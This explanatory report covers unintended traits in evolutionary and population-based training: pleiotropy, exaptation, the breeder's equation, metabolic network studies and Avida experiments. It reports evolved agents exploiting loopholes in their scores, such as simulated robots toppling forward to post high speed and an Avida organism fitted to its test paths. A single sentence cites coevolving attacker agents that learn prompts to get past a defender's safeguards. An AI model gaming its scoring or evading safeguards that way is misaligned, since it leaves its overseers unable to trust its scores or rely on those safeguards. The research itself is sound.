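# Unanticipated side effects in evolutionary and population-based training of AI systems

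## What selection specifies and what it leaves open

Evolutionary algorithms are programs that search for good designs by imitating natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate designs, tests them, copies the better ones with small random changes, and tests the copies. Researchers developed the idea under several names in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers now use it where they can measure how good a design is but can't work out the best one directly. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, give the example of an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The algorithm tried thousands of designs, many in shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to draw, and one of the designs flew on the spacecraft.

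Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that evolution happens wherever replication, variation and selection come together, even outside biology. Designers now apply the same process to robot controllers, neural networks and AI agents built from language models. Their test usually covers only part of what such a system does, so populations under selection develop behaviours and abilities that the written test does not specify. This report calls these traits *side effects*.

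### One generation

Suppose designers want a fast legged robot. They start with 100 simulated robots. Each begins as a list of random numbers that sets its leg lengths and the connection strengths of the small neural network driving its motors. This list is the robot's *genotype*. A program uses it to build the robot's body and controller, which together are its *phenotype*. The simulator runs each phenotype for ten seconds and records its average speed. That speed is the robot's *fitness*, which determines its chances of reproducing.

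Next the algorithm selects parents. Eiben and Smith describe a typical scheme whose numbers also fit the robot example. The algorithm picks 50 parents from the 100, with chances proportional to fitness, and pairs them at random. Each pair produces two offspring that mix the parents' genotypes. The algorithm then mutates every offspring, for instance by adding a small random number to each value, and the 50 parents and 50 offspring form the next generation. Truncation selection is harsher because only the top fraction breeds. According to *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, this often makes the population converge quickly but can reduce its diversity.

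Side effects enter this loop through selection and inheritance. Selection uses only the fitness number, so a robot with a bizarre gait and one with a sensible gait have equal prospects if their speeds match. Parents then pass on values from the whole genotype, including those that had nothing to do with speed. For robots, the fitness number also reflects the design only indirectly. Eiben and Smith point out that behaviour comes between phenotype and fitness and depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, and that the link from design details to the target is very weak and noisy.

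### Networks that learn between copies

A robot in the loop above keeps the same controller throughout its life. Neural networks, however, usually get their abilities by learning, and population-based training combines learning with selection. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to address the difficulty of choosing *hyperparameters*, the settings that govern learning, such as the learning rate (which scales each correction to the network's weights). A network's results depend heavily on these settings, but good values are hard to guess and may change during training.

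In population-based training, a few dozen networks train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. After a fixed stretch of learning, the program ranks them by score and overwrites each network in the bottom 20% with the weights and hyperparameters of one drawn at random from the top 20%. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step *exploit*. In the next step, *explore*, the program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, and learning resumes. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, 40 agents trained this way averaged 106% of human performance, against 93% for a random search with the same number of agents.

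In population-based training, learning and selection can use different scores. Each network learns by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections and requires a score that can be differentiated. Selection can use any number, so networks can be copied according to the metric the designers care about even when that metric can't be differentiated. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the use of two scores with a toy problem. The true target is Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which reaches its maximum of 1.2 when both parameters are zero. The learners can't maximize Q directly, so they maximize a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters.

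Two workers start at θ = (0.9, 0.9). One has h = (1, 0), so its training pushes θ₀ to zero and never changes θ₁. It ends with Q = 1.2 − 0.81, or about 0.4. The other has h = (0, 1) and gets stuck at the same Q with the parameters swapped. But if the weaker worker copies the stronger one's solution every four steps and slightly changes its update direction, the pair reaches the true optimum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

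The leftover θ₁ stays at 0.9 only because the stand-in had no term for it. In a real network, it is usually harder to see which parts training has left unchanged, but copying includes them too. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained image generators, each copy included both the generator and the discriminator, a second network that evaluates the images during training, although the selection score depended only on the images.

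Methods differ in what a copy inherits, and so in which side effects can spread. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), 150 agents each learned for 1,000 episodes before being tested, and the best 15 reproduced. Their offspring started with the weights the parents had before learning, so a bad habit picked up in training ends with the agent that learned it, unless the inherited weights make it easy to learn again. Population-based training copies the trained weights, including any bad habits. It can also spread the results of luck. Jaderberg and colleagues note that when an agent happens to explore its environment well, its weights soon spread to others.

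### The score and everything else

The speed test on the track is the *stated criterion*, the score or test that the designers wrote down and the algorithm uses to choose which individuals to copy. *Effective selection* is everything that affects which individuals get copied, including rivals, resource limits and flaws in the test.

In a textbook evolutionary algorithm, fitness scores and reproductive success nearly coincide, because designers define fitness in advance and it drives reproduction. Eiben and Smith contrast this with nature, where an observer infers fitness afterwards from which organisms survived and bred. Some digital systems are like nature in having no score. Their programs compete for processor time or for memory in which to write their genomes, and Lehman and colleagues treat this as one of the two common modes of digital selection.

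Even when selection uses a score, the timing of the test can select for something the score doesn't measure. Population-based training is greedy, meaning that it copies whichever networks are ahead at the moment of comparison. Even if the metric is plain accuracy, this favors networks that become accurate soon. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how this can produce worse networks than good hand-tuned schedules, which often keep the learning rate high for a large part of training before lowering it.

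*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) gives a cleaner demonstration, using 100 small simulated wheeled robots that passed their genotypes to each other in an arena scattered with red and green pucks. Each robot drove around for about 2,000 time steps while broadcasting its genotype over a short distance. Its controller then expired, and the robot sat still for 200 steps as an "egg" that received genotypes from passing robots. It then adopted one of them, with mutations, and started driving again. In the main experiment, eggs were more likely to adopt genotypes whose carriers had collected more pucks. In the control experiment, they chose at random, without any score.

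The control populations adapted even though nobody had set driving or puck collecting as a goal for them. After an early dip, the number of genotypes reaching eggs rose and levelled off at about 40 per 1,000 steps, much the same as in the main experiment. A robot that stands still meets few eggs, so the set-up itself selects for driving around. The control robots also collected some pucks by accident, because they ran over them while driving, but far fewer than the robots selected for collecting them.

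Haasdijk and colleagues then tried to measure effective selection in the main experiment. They split the robots by whether they had offspring and by whether they had driven more or less than the median distance, and tested how likely the association was to arise by chance. Early on, distance made little difference. Later, almost no robot that had driven less than 2,500 pixels had more than one offspring. Shortening the robots' transmission range made the pressure to drive farther build more slowly and stay lower, so a radio setting changed what the population was selected for. The measurement can't separate the advantage of driving from the advantage of collecting pucks, since a robot has to drive to collect them, and the control runs are better evidence on that point.

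In their review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017) conclude that selection pressure comes from both the objective and the environment. The two can conflict, for instance when a task is risky or uses up resources that robots need to survive.

Rules about crowding have the same kind of influence. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), small neural agents live on a grid and can reproduce only if they have at least 8 units of energy and an empty cell for the offspring. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 if that cell has at most two genetically similar neighbours, and 0.5 if it has more. The energy cost also rises once a species passes 40 members. These rules give an advantage to agents whose kind is rare and thinly spread, although they contain no bonus for being unusual. A trait that nobody asked for may therefore still have been selected, and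 showing that nothing selected it requires an experiment.

### Four cases on one track

In the walking robot example, the designers score average speed over ten seconds. A trait they never wanted can arise in at least four ways.

The population might evolve tall, stiff bodies that topple forward, because a falling body covers ground quickly and the trial lasts only ten seconds. This is a *loophole*, a trait that raises the written score but defeats its purpose. Karl Sims's simulated creatures did almost the same thing in the 1990s, until Sims let their bodies settle before the measurement began. Falling is a side effect because the designers scored speed when they wanted walking, but selection favors it directly.

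Suppose the fastest walkers also nod their heads. A single rhythm generator in the controller drives both the legs and the neck, so a mutation that speeds up the legs also speeds up the nodding. Biologists use the term *pleiotropy* for one gene affecting several traits. The robot walks just as fast with its neck locked, so the nodding is a *by-product*, a trait that came along with a selected one and so far has no use of its own.

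The nodding may later become useful. Suppose the designers add low hurdles to the track, and each robot has a distance sensor in its head that has never affected its legs. The nodding already sweeps this sensor up and down over the ground ahead, so a mutation that connects the sensor to the legs immediately increases the robot's average speed. From then on, selection maintains the nodding because it contributes to speed. This is *exaptation*, the recruitment of an existing trait for a function it did not evolve to serve. Lehman and colleagues give the example of feathers, which on a leading theory first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and only later served for flight. The robots' stated criterion is average speed throughout, and only the track changes.

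Finally, two separately bred populations, red and blue, might share the track. The reds evolve wide-swinging legs that knock their neighbours off balance, and the blues evolve a low, braced stance. Bracing slows the blues slightly, so it would die out on an empty track, but it spreads when they run beside the reds. Once most blues are braced, selection favours reds that shove more effectively. This is *coevolution*, in which two or more populations, or agents and their tasks, evolve and each changes the selection on the other.

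*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as co-evolving only if at least two evolving parts keep reshaping each other's further evolution. Contact alone isn't enough. If the designers froze the reds' genotypes, bracing would be an ordinary adaptation to an obstacle. The survey's examples from current AI include pairs of language-model agents in which an attacker learns to write prompts that get past a defender's safeguards while the defender learns to refuse them.

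The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. A strict designer could call shoving a loophole too, arguing that a robot's score should not have depended on who was running in the next lane. But the remedies differ. A better speed measurement eliminates the falling and leaves the nodding unchanged, while the bracing lasts as long as the reds keep shoving.

### The other meaning of "side effect"

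In AI safety, "side effect" can also mean harm that a system does to its surroundings while completing a task. A robot that tramples a flower bed on its way to the finish line has a side effect in that sense, even if engineers wrote its whole controller by hand. The nodding head is a side effect only in the evolutionary sense, since it harms nothing. Both meanings apply to the red robots, whose evolved way of running also knocks over other machines. Bredeche and colleagues raise a related concern that robots that go on adapting after deployment may develop in directions their users find undesirable, and that close supervision may be impossible in just the situations where such robots are most useful.

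### Evolution that keeps going

Many populations stop changing, and then none of these traits can appear. *Stagnation* is a lasting halt in the appearance of new adaptive traits, whatever its cause. The robots, for example, may settle permanently on one gait, perhaps because no faster gait exists or because every route to one passes through slower gaits.

Researchers in artificial life build evolving systems to study the principles of life, and they call some of these systems open-ended. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop, loosely defines an open-ended system as one that can go on producing new kinds of organism without coming to rest. Participants agreed little on a more precise definition or on how to measure open-endedness. Some definitions also require that complexity increase. Alastair Channon, one of the speakers, objected to that requirement,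 but he also argued that a continuing supply of new adaptive traits is not sufficient. If selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, for example, the strings can keep getting longer, and each increase counts as a new adaptation although nothing interesting has happened. The participants concluded that there is more than one valid kind of open-endedness.

Exaptation connects this problem to side effects. When the hurdles appeared, the robots that already nodded could adapt that motion into a sweep, while a population without any such useless motion would have had to evolve the sweep from nothing. The same by-products that a designer who wants a predictable machine would try to avoid may be what allows an evolving system to keep producing new traits. It remains to find out when populations acquire traits outside the stated criterion and when evolution stops producing them.

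## How selecting for one trait produces others

The robots acquired their nod because one rhythm generator drove both the legs and the neck. Animal breeders also find that selecting for one trait shifts others, and they call the shift in an unselected trait a *correlated response*. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, such as height or speed, has a short equation for the size of this response.

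### The breeder's equation for several traits

Russell Lande put the equation into its modern form in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Here z lists the population's average for each trait, and Δz is the change in those averages over one generation. β is the *selection gradient*, whose entries each give the slope of relative fitness against one trait while the others stay fixed. G is a table of the population's inherited variation. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much individuals differ genetically in each trait. Its other entries are covariances, which measure how far two traits vary together genetically. Pleiotropy is the usual source of a lasting covariance.

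Let the first trait be walking speed and the second the amount of nodding, in units that make both variances 1, and let their covariance be 0.6. The designers reward speed and ignore nodding, so G = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]] and β = (0.5, 0). Multiplying out gives:

Change in speed = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

Change in nodding = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

Selection for speed makes the average robot nod 0.3 units more, although nodding itself did not increase any robot's number of offspring. If the covariance between speed and nodding were zero, the same selection would raise speed by 0.5 and leave nodding unchanged. If the covariance were −0.6, nodding would fall by 0.3. In the first case, designers could keep nodding constant by penalizing it with a gradient of −0.3, but speed would then rise by only 0.32, so pleiotropy can also slow the response to selection.

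The change in the averages alone isn't enough to tell whether selection acted on both traits or on only one. A population with no covariance, under direct selection of (0.5, 0.3), would also shift by 0.5 and 0.3. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure the genetic covariance matrix G or do an experiment, such as locking the robots' necks.

The prediction holds only under strong assumptions. The inherited trait values have to follow a multivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in several dimensions. The effects of genes have to add up, so that offspring on average match the mean of their parents' inherited values. Only selection may change the trait averages, which rules out biased mutation and a changing environment. β has to include every selected trait that covaries with the measured ones. If strong motors raise fitness and are correlated with nodding, a researcher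 who leaves out motor strength will wrongly conclude that selection favoured nodding. Many digital populations reproduce by copying whole genomes, so their G has to include every inherited association, even an accidental one between two mutations that arose in the same ancestor.

The main problem with predicting over many generations is that G describes one population at one moment. Selection reduces variation by making the favoured variants common, while mutation supplies new variation with different covariances. A single mutation that gave the neck its own rhythm generator could break most of the link between speed and nodding. Multiplying the example by ten, to predict 5 units of speed and 3 of nodding after ten generations, assumes that G stays constant.

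The equation also covers only traits that already vary. If no robot can climb, the variance in climbing is zero, and the equation predicts that none ever will. To predict new abilities, researchers can instead take systems selected for one ability and count what else they can do.

### Counting unselected abilities

A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turn food into the molecules that make up the cell. A computer can predict from the list of reactions whether the cell can live on a given food. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) used such predictions to count the foods a cell can live on when selection has required only one.

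The viability test was flux balance analysis, which assumes that the cell uses up every intermediate molecule as fast as it makes it. This gives the condition Sv = 0, where v lists the rates of all reactions and S records how many molecules of each kind every reaction makes or consumes. The method finds the rates that produce the most new cell material while satisfying this condition and staying within set limits. A network counts as viable on glucose if it can make all 63 essential building blocks with glucose as its only carbon source.

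Barve and Wagner started from the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,397 reactions, not counting those that carry molecules in and out of the cell. At each step their program added a random reaction from a catalogue of 5,906 and deleted another at random. If the deletion left the network unable to live on glucose, the program tried a different deletion. *E. coli* can live on all 50 of the carbon sources in the study, so networks that still resembled it would have inflated the results. The program therefore kept one network after every 5,000 swaps, until it had 500. They then did the same for each of the other 49 carbon sources.

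Of the 500 glucose networks, 96% could live on at least one other carbon source, and the average network could live on 4.86 others. The extra sources differed from network to network, and their number depended heavily on which source the program had required. Networks chosen for acetate could use 9.75 others on average, while networks chosen for deoxyadenosine could use only 0.1.

The 500 networks are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so a smaller system that researchers can search completely is a useful check. Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015), in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*, treated every subset of the 51 reactions at the core of *E. coli*'s energy metabolism as a possible network. They tested all 2⁵¹ networks, or about 2.25 million billion, on ten carbon sources. At a hundredth of a second per calculation, checking each network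 on a single source would take one processor about 700,000 years, so they used two shortcuts. Six of the reactions are indispensable on every source, so any network missing any of them fails. Removing reactions from a network that fails can also never make it work, so one failure rules out all the smaller networks inside it.

In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, Hosseini and Wagner (2016) used this complete map to count unselected abilities. Of the networks viable on glucose, 95% could live on at least one of the other nine sources, largely because nearly all of them could use fructose, a close chemical relative of glucose. Only 11.7% could live on malate, and fewer than 10% on any one of the other seven. The networks viable on acetate were more versatile and could use 5.27 other sources on average.

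The dependence can also be mostly one-way. A third of the acetate networks could live on glucose, but only 0.23% of the glucose networks could live on acetate. A covariance is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. Hosseini and Wagner trace such differences to the position of each source in the network. Cells make malate from fumarate, for example, so every network that can live on fumarate can also live on malate, but only about half of the malate networks can live on fumarate.

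### Spare parts and shared parts

Some unselected abilities use only reactions that the selected ability needs, while others depend on spare reactions. Hosseini and Wagner tested this with minimal metabolic networks, which stop working if they lose any reaction. Of the 161 minimal networks for glucose, 154 could also use another carbon source. For acetate, only 16 of 76 could, but the share rose to over 60% when the researchers added five reactions.

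Evolution tends to remove surplus parts. Szappanos, Fritzemeier and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion*, point out that free-living bacteria quickly disable and then lose genes that bring no benefit. They doubt that useless reactions accumulate until they happen to form a useful pathway. They propose instead that each new reaction is useful in some environment and later becomes part of a larger pathway in another.

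Researchers tested the idea on *E. coli* with two related chemicals, propylene glycol and ethylene glycol, neither of which the ordinary bacterium can live on. They found no mutant that could grow on either chemical among about 100 billion ordinary cells. A strain with a mutation rate about 1,000 times higher produced rare mutants that grew on propylene glycol, but none that grew on ethylene glycol. After the bacteria had adapted to propylene glycol, about 4 in a billion could also grow on ethylene glycol, at least a hundredfold increase in the rate of adaptation. Growth on both chemicals requires the enzyme FucO. Producing more FucO is enough for growth on propylene glycol, while growth on ethylene glycol also requires more of a second enzyme, AldA.

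The gene-loss argument is strong against abilities that rest on spare reactions, but much weaker against the 154 minimal glucose networks, where losing any reaction would also destroy the ability to live on glucose. It still has some force there because Hosseini and Wagner assumed that every network could bring each food into the cell. A real bacterium that never encountered fructose might lose the gene for importing it. Barve and Wagner reply that 84% of *E. coli*'s transporters carry more than one kind of molecule.

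The two metabolic studies measured how much unselected ability is available for evolution to use, but not how often real evolution has used it. Their networks are random or exhaustive collections rather than products of natural evolution, and the calculations leave out how cells regulate their enzymes. Hosseini and Wagner state that their method can't identify any particular trait as an exaptation.

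Bacteria selected for one ability can gain others that were not selected for. In *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation…*, Karve and Wagner (2022) grew *E. coli* with one, three or five antibiotics until the bacteria tolerated them. They then tested the evolved bacteria in 52 environments, each with a different growth-inhibiting substance, where neither ancestral strain could grow. All the evolved populations could grow in several of them. Populations that had faced more antibiotics could grow in more of these environments, while a 22-fold higher mutation rate made no clear difference. Genome sequencing suggested that the cause was pleiotropic mutations, which affect several traits at once, in genes for multi-drug resistance, including those for a pump that expels many different substances from the cell.

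The populations exposed to several antibiotics had also evolved for about 600 generations, compared with 100 to 200 for the others. The link with the number of antibiotics remained when Karve and Wagner corrected for time, but they compared only eight environments, and only one had five antibiotics.

*The Origins of Specialization* describes a similar pattern in *E. coli* selected on glucose alone. Over their first 2,000 generations, populations in a long-running experiment gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. A screen of one well-studied clone's respiration on many substances found 171 gains and 32 losses relative to the ancestor.

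Two individuals with the same score may carry different side effects. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* describes how mutants with similar advantages under the conditions of selection can differ in ways that affect their fitness only when the environment changes. Someone who breeds robots or neural networks therefore can't tell from the final score which side effects a particular winner carries.

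### How Avida works

Avida, a software platform for evolution experiments, can keep a complete record of how an old trait took on a new function, which living populations rarely leave. Its organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Each has a genome, a circular list of instructions of 26 kinds, and a simulated processor that carries them out. Part of the list copies the genome one instruction at a time, sometimes with errors. The offspring then replaces the program in a nearby cell of a grid, so programs that copy themselves faster spread.

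A program reads in strings of 32 ones and zeros, manipulates them and outputs a result. If the result is the correct answer for a rewarded logic function, the program gets more processor time and so runs faster from then on.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions. The only logic operation among the 26 available instructions is *nand*, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so programs have to build all the other functions from it. The hardest of the nine is EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. It takes at least five *nand* operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

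Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the fewest nand operations the function needs. The two simplest functions doubled it, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program could earn each reward only once in its life, and it earned nothing for a function if any of the 32 digits in its output was wrong.

### The EQU experiment

Each of 50 populations started with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of those instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Each copy contained about 0.2 mutations on average, and no single mutation could produce even the simplest logic function. After roughly 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved the logic function EQU.

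Lenski and colleagues traced one population's line of descent to the program that first computed EQU. It appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the helpful steps added a logic function, sometimes in place of a simpler one. The last step changed a single instruction, which produced EQU and destroyed the program's ability to compute AND.

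To find which instructions EQU depended on, the researchers replaced each instruction in turn with a blank and checked which functions the program lost. EQU needed 35 of the genome's 60 instructions. Twenty-two of the 35 also served simpler functions, and three were essential for copying. All but one of the 35 were in place before the program could compute EQU, so the final mutation connected instructions that had evolved for other purposes.

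To test whether the simpler functions had mattered, Lenski and colleagues ran a control experiment with another 50 populations, rewarding only EQU and none of the other eight functions. None of these populations evolved EQU, even though they produced more genotypes on average, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million. The researchers then removed the rewards for just one or two of the simpler functions, testing all 36 possible combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, a little below the 46% with all the rewards, but chance could account for the difference. Rewards for some simpler functions were necessary for EQU to evolve, but no particular one was.

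The experiment is a clear case of exaptation, since instructions that evolved for one function became parts of another. But most of those instructions were adaptations that had already been earning rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether useless by-products also serve as raw material.

Unrewarded functions seem not to last long. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, ran 20 Avida populations in which no logic function was rewarded. On average, 6.4 of the nine functions appeared at some point, but none ever spread to 4% of a population. Neither EQU nor XOR, which gives 1 where two strings differ, ever appeared.

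A useless function can last if it shares instructions with a useful one. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) studied programs from an earlier experiment that had rewarded only EQU, each time a program performed it. Ten populations descended from one versatile ancestor lost most of their other functions, but all ten kept the unrewarded function OR, which gives 1 where either input is 1. In one population, the most common program performed EQU 361 times in its life and OR 91 times. Across the ten populations, the number of times programs performed EQU and the number of times they performed OR had a correlation of 0.81.

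In the ancestor's genome, blanking any instruction that OR needed also destroyed EQU, so mutations could not remove OR without losing EQU's reward. EQU also needed instructions that OR did not, so mutations could remove EQU and leave OR intact. Consistent with this, Ostrowski and colleagues found that the correlated responses were often lopsided. Selection for EQU preserved or increased a simpler function, but selection for the simpler function led to the complete loss of EQU.

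They also tried to separate the functions by rewarding one and punishing the other, with 100 populations in each environment. Most pairs separated, because new mutations eventually made it possible to perform one function without the other. A by-product in Avida is therefore fairly likely to persist when it isn't under selection, but selecting against it can usually remove it.

### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

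The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried this genotype, but one of them produced the offspring that computed EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first program that computed EQU, and the program lost that ability.

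Biologists call this *sign epistasis*, meaning that a mutation harmful in one genetic background is helpful in another. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful mutation.

These cases show that harmful mutations can contribute to an innovation, but a population might have evolved it without them. Testing that requires preventing harmful mutations, which is impossible with bacteria but feasible in Avida. In Bill O'Neill's article *Digital Evolution* (2003), Lenski explains that the software tests each mutation before it enters the population, then allows or blocks it according to its effect on fitness.

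In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues compared populations in which they blocked harmful mutations with unrestricted ones. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations opened routes across fitness valleys, regions of poorer designs that separate a population from better ones. Covert adds in a blog post that such crossings are extremely rare, that evolution may stall for very long periods without them, and that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will lead to one.

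The effect doesn't depend on Avida's instruction set. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated populations of RNA molecules that reproduce asexually. Mutations that started out harmful accumulated almost as fast as ones that started out beneficial, without holding back adaptation. This was partly because many of the harmful mutations became beneficial as they spread.

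A designer who filters out every variant that scores worse than its parent may end up with a worse result. Such a filter would have rejected the program that lost NAND one step before its descendants gained EQU.

### A program that counted its steps

In the EQU experiment, the researchers had specified the function that evolved. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior…* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes an ability that the researchers had neither rewarded nor expected. They were studying how memory evolves. Each organism had its own grid with a winding path of food cells, some of which signalled a turn. The organism's bonus doubled for every new path cell it visited, and each move off the path cancelled one doubling. During evolution, each organism met one of four fixed paths, two with only left turns and two with only right turns.

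The researchers thought the best possible strategy was to follow the signals, step one cell off the end and stop, since an organism could find the end only by stepping past it. Organisms in some populations did this. But in one of the 50 populations, the organisms did better on the right-turn paths by following the path to its end and turning back without stepping off it. This earned them the largest possible bonus, twice what the expected best strategy would have earned.

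Grabowski and colleagues changed the paths to work out how the organism navigated. When they lengthened a familiar right-turn path, the organism turned around before it reached the new end, because it had been counting its steps and turning at a set distance. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it turned the wrong way at the first corner, wandered off and failed to reproduce. On a long unfamiliar right-turn path, it followed the food to the end but still failed to reproduce, so its copying had come to depend on the step counter.

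Step-counting earned a reward on the paths where the organisms used it, so it is a side effect but not a by-product. It evolved once in 50 attempts, which shows that selecting for path-following can produce a counter but gives little idea of how often it will. The case also shows why a high score can mislead, since this organism looked like an unusually good navigator on the original paths. Only new paths revealed that it had evolved to fit the lengths of the old ones.

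### Do Avida's rewards decide the outcome?

Some critics doubt that biologists can learn anything from Avida. The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala told O'Neill, "Computers can give you only what you put in." Nelson and Sanford object more specifically that Avida's built-in rewards are far too large. The smallest doubles a program's fitness and the largest multiplies it by 32, whereas biologists consider a change of 1% to 10% large. All nine rewards together multiply fitness by more than 33 million. In Nelson and Sanford's runs with the standard settings, average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations.

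In Avida runs where every function earned the same reward, smaller than the standard rewards, no functions evolved at a benefit of 7.5% or less, and populations that already had functions lost them. Half of the available functions are estimated to evolve at a benefit of about 20%. At 25%, an average of 5.8 of the nine functions evolved, compared with 8.6 under the standard rewards.

Given their results, the 23 successes in 50 can't be taken as an estimate of how often nature produces something as complex as EQU. But the 25% runs show that logic functions can evolve without a doubling of fitness. That average doesn't show how often EQU was among them, so it is still uncertain how easily EQU itself evolves under modest rewards.

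The thresholds also depend on the mutation rate. Nelson and Sanford's starting program picked up 0.85 mutations per copy, almost four times the 0.225 of Lenski and colleagues. Suppose a function depends on ten instructions. At Nelson and Sanford's rate of copying errors, about 7% of offspring have a change in at least one of the ten, compared with about 2.5% at the earlier rate. If each such change destroys the function, the function's benefit has to outweigh that loss in every generation. A 5% reward would then be too small at the higher rate but might be enough at the lower one. When Nelson and Sanford lowered the mutation rate, functions became more common within populations, but they tested this only with the large standard rewards. They say the threshold will differ between systems.

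The objection does not undermine the main conclusion of the EQU experiment, because that conclusion is based on a comparison within Avida. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processor time by 32 in both sets of 50 populations, but EQU evolved only in the set that also rewarded simpler functions, so a large reward for the final function was not enough by itself.

Critics can still object that the researchers chose a convenient series of rewards leading to EQU. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck" and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That answer is fair, but the experiment only shows what happens when such stages exist, not how often they occur in nature or in engineering problems. It also shows that EQU could still evolve when any one or two of the intermediate rewards were removed. Designers' rewards aren't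 the only possible source of such stages, since *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that parasites can also drive the evolution of complex traits in Avida.

The realism of the rewards matters less to engineers, because they set the rewards themselves. The size of an advantage may hardly matter under truncation selection, since a robot that clears the cutoff by 1% is as certain to reproduce as one that clears it by a factor of 32. Nelson and Sanford note that other researchers got better performance from Avida with truncation selection, and they take this as a sign that random variation in which organisms reproduce is an important source of noise in the standard version.

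## Why evolution stalls when traits cannot interact

The robots' nodding became useful because it moved the distance sensor in each robot's head. Suppose the designers had written a simpler simulator in which the head has no weight and carries no sensor. Fast walkers would still nod, but no hurdle or rival could ever make the nodding useful, because moving the head would change nothing else in the simulation. Gaps like this may help to explain why digital evolution produces fewer new kinds of trait than nature does. The argument has four steps:

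1. A new function usually begins when an existing trait affects something that it did not affect before, as when the nodding came to affect how the robots placed their legs.
2. Physical parts have many properties, so unplanned effects are common. A real nodding head would shift the robot's balance, and its motor would draw current, make noise and give off heat.
3. A simulation contains only the interactions that its designer coded.
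4. Once evolution has used those interactions, the remaining by-products have nothing left to affect. They stay inert, and no new function can grow out of them.

Most of this argument comes from the artificial life researcher Tim Taylor. In *Creativity in Evolution* (1999), Taylor complained that the designers of evolving systems thought hard about how individuals copy themselves but said little about how they should interact. Most of the resulting systems seemed able to produce only "more-of-the-same" innovations, such as more efficient code. In a longer version of the paper (2001), Taylor gives the example of Echo, John Holland's model of adaptive agents, in which an agent's genes can encode only actions from a fixed list, such as attack, defence and the exchange of resources.

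Taylor also describes how exaptation could go further in a less restricted world, where an organism could duplicate a structure that has gained a second use and adapt one copy to each use.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell argue that a simulated animal can never evolve to sense something its designer left out. The designer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor, and has to leave out most of the world or the program becomes too slow to run. In nature, existing parts can take on new functions. Their example is a bone that once supported the gills of fish, later propped up the jaw and now carries sound in the mammalian ear.

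The fourth step combines these points and goes further than Taylor, who claims that such systems miss one route to new kinds of trait, but not that they stop evolving.

### Which novelties go missing

In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty, adapting a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues. Suppose a population of virtual creatures crawls like snakes. A longer body is an *exploratory* novelty because the existing description of the system already includes body length. Walking on legs is an *expansive* novelty because it requires a new description, but one that still uses the familiar concept of moving forward over land. Flight is a *transformational* novelty because it requires a new concept. The classification depends on the observer's initial description, so two observers can classify the same trait differently.

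Taylor connects transformational novelty to parts with several properties. A part may evolve for its mechanical properties and also happen to conduct electricity or respond to light. If the second property proves useful, the part becomes what Taylor calls a *transdomain bridge*, which opens a new domain to evolution. A part can also have several properties within one domain, like an enzyme that speeds up more than one reaction, and this can lead to expansive novelties. According to Taylor, most computational systems lack such parts, and the systems that benefit most from this route place their creatures in a simulated physical world.

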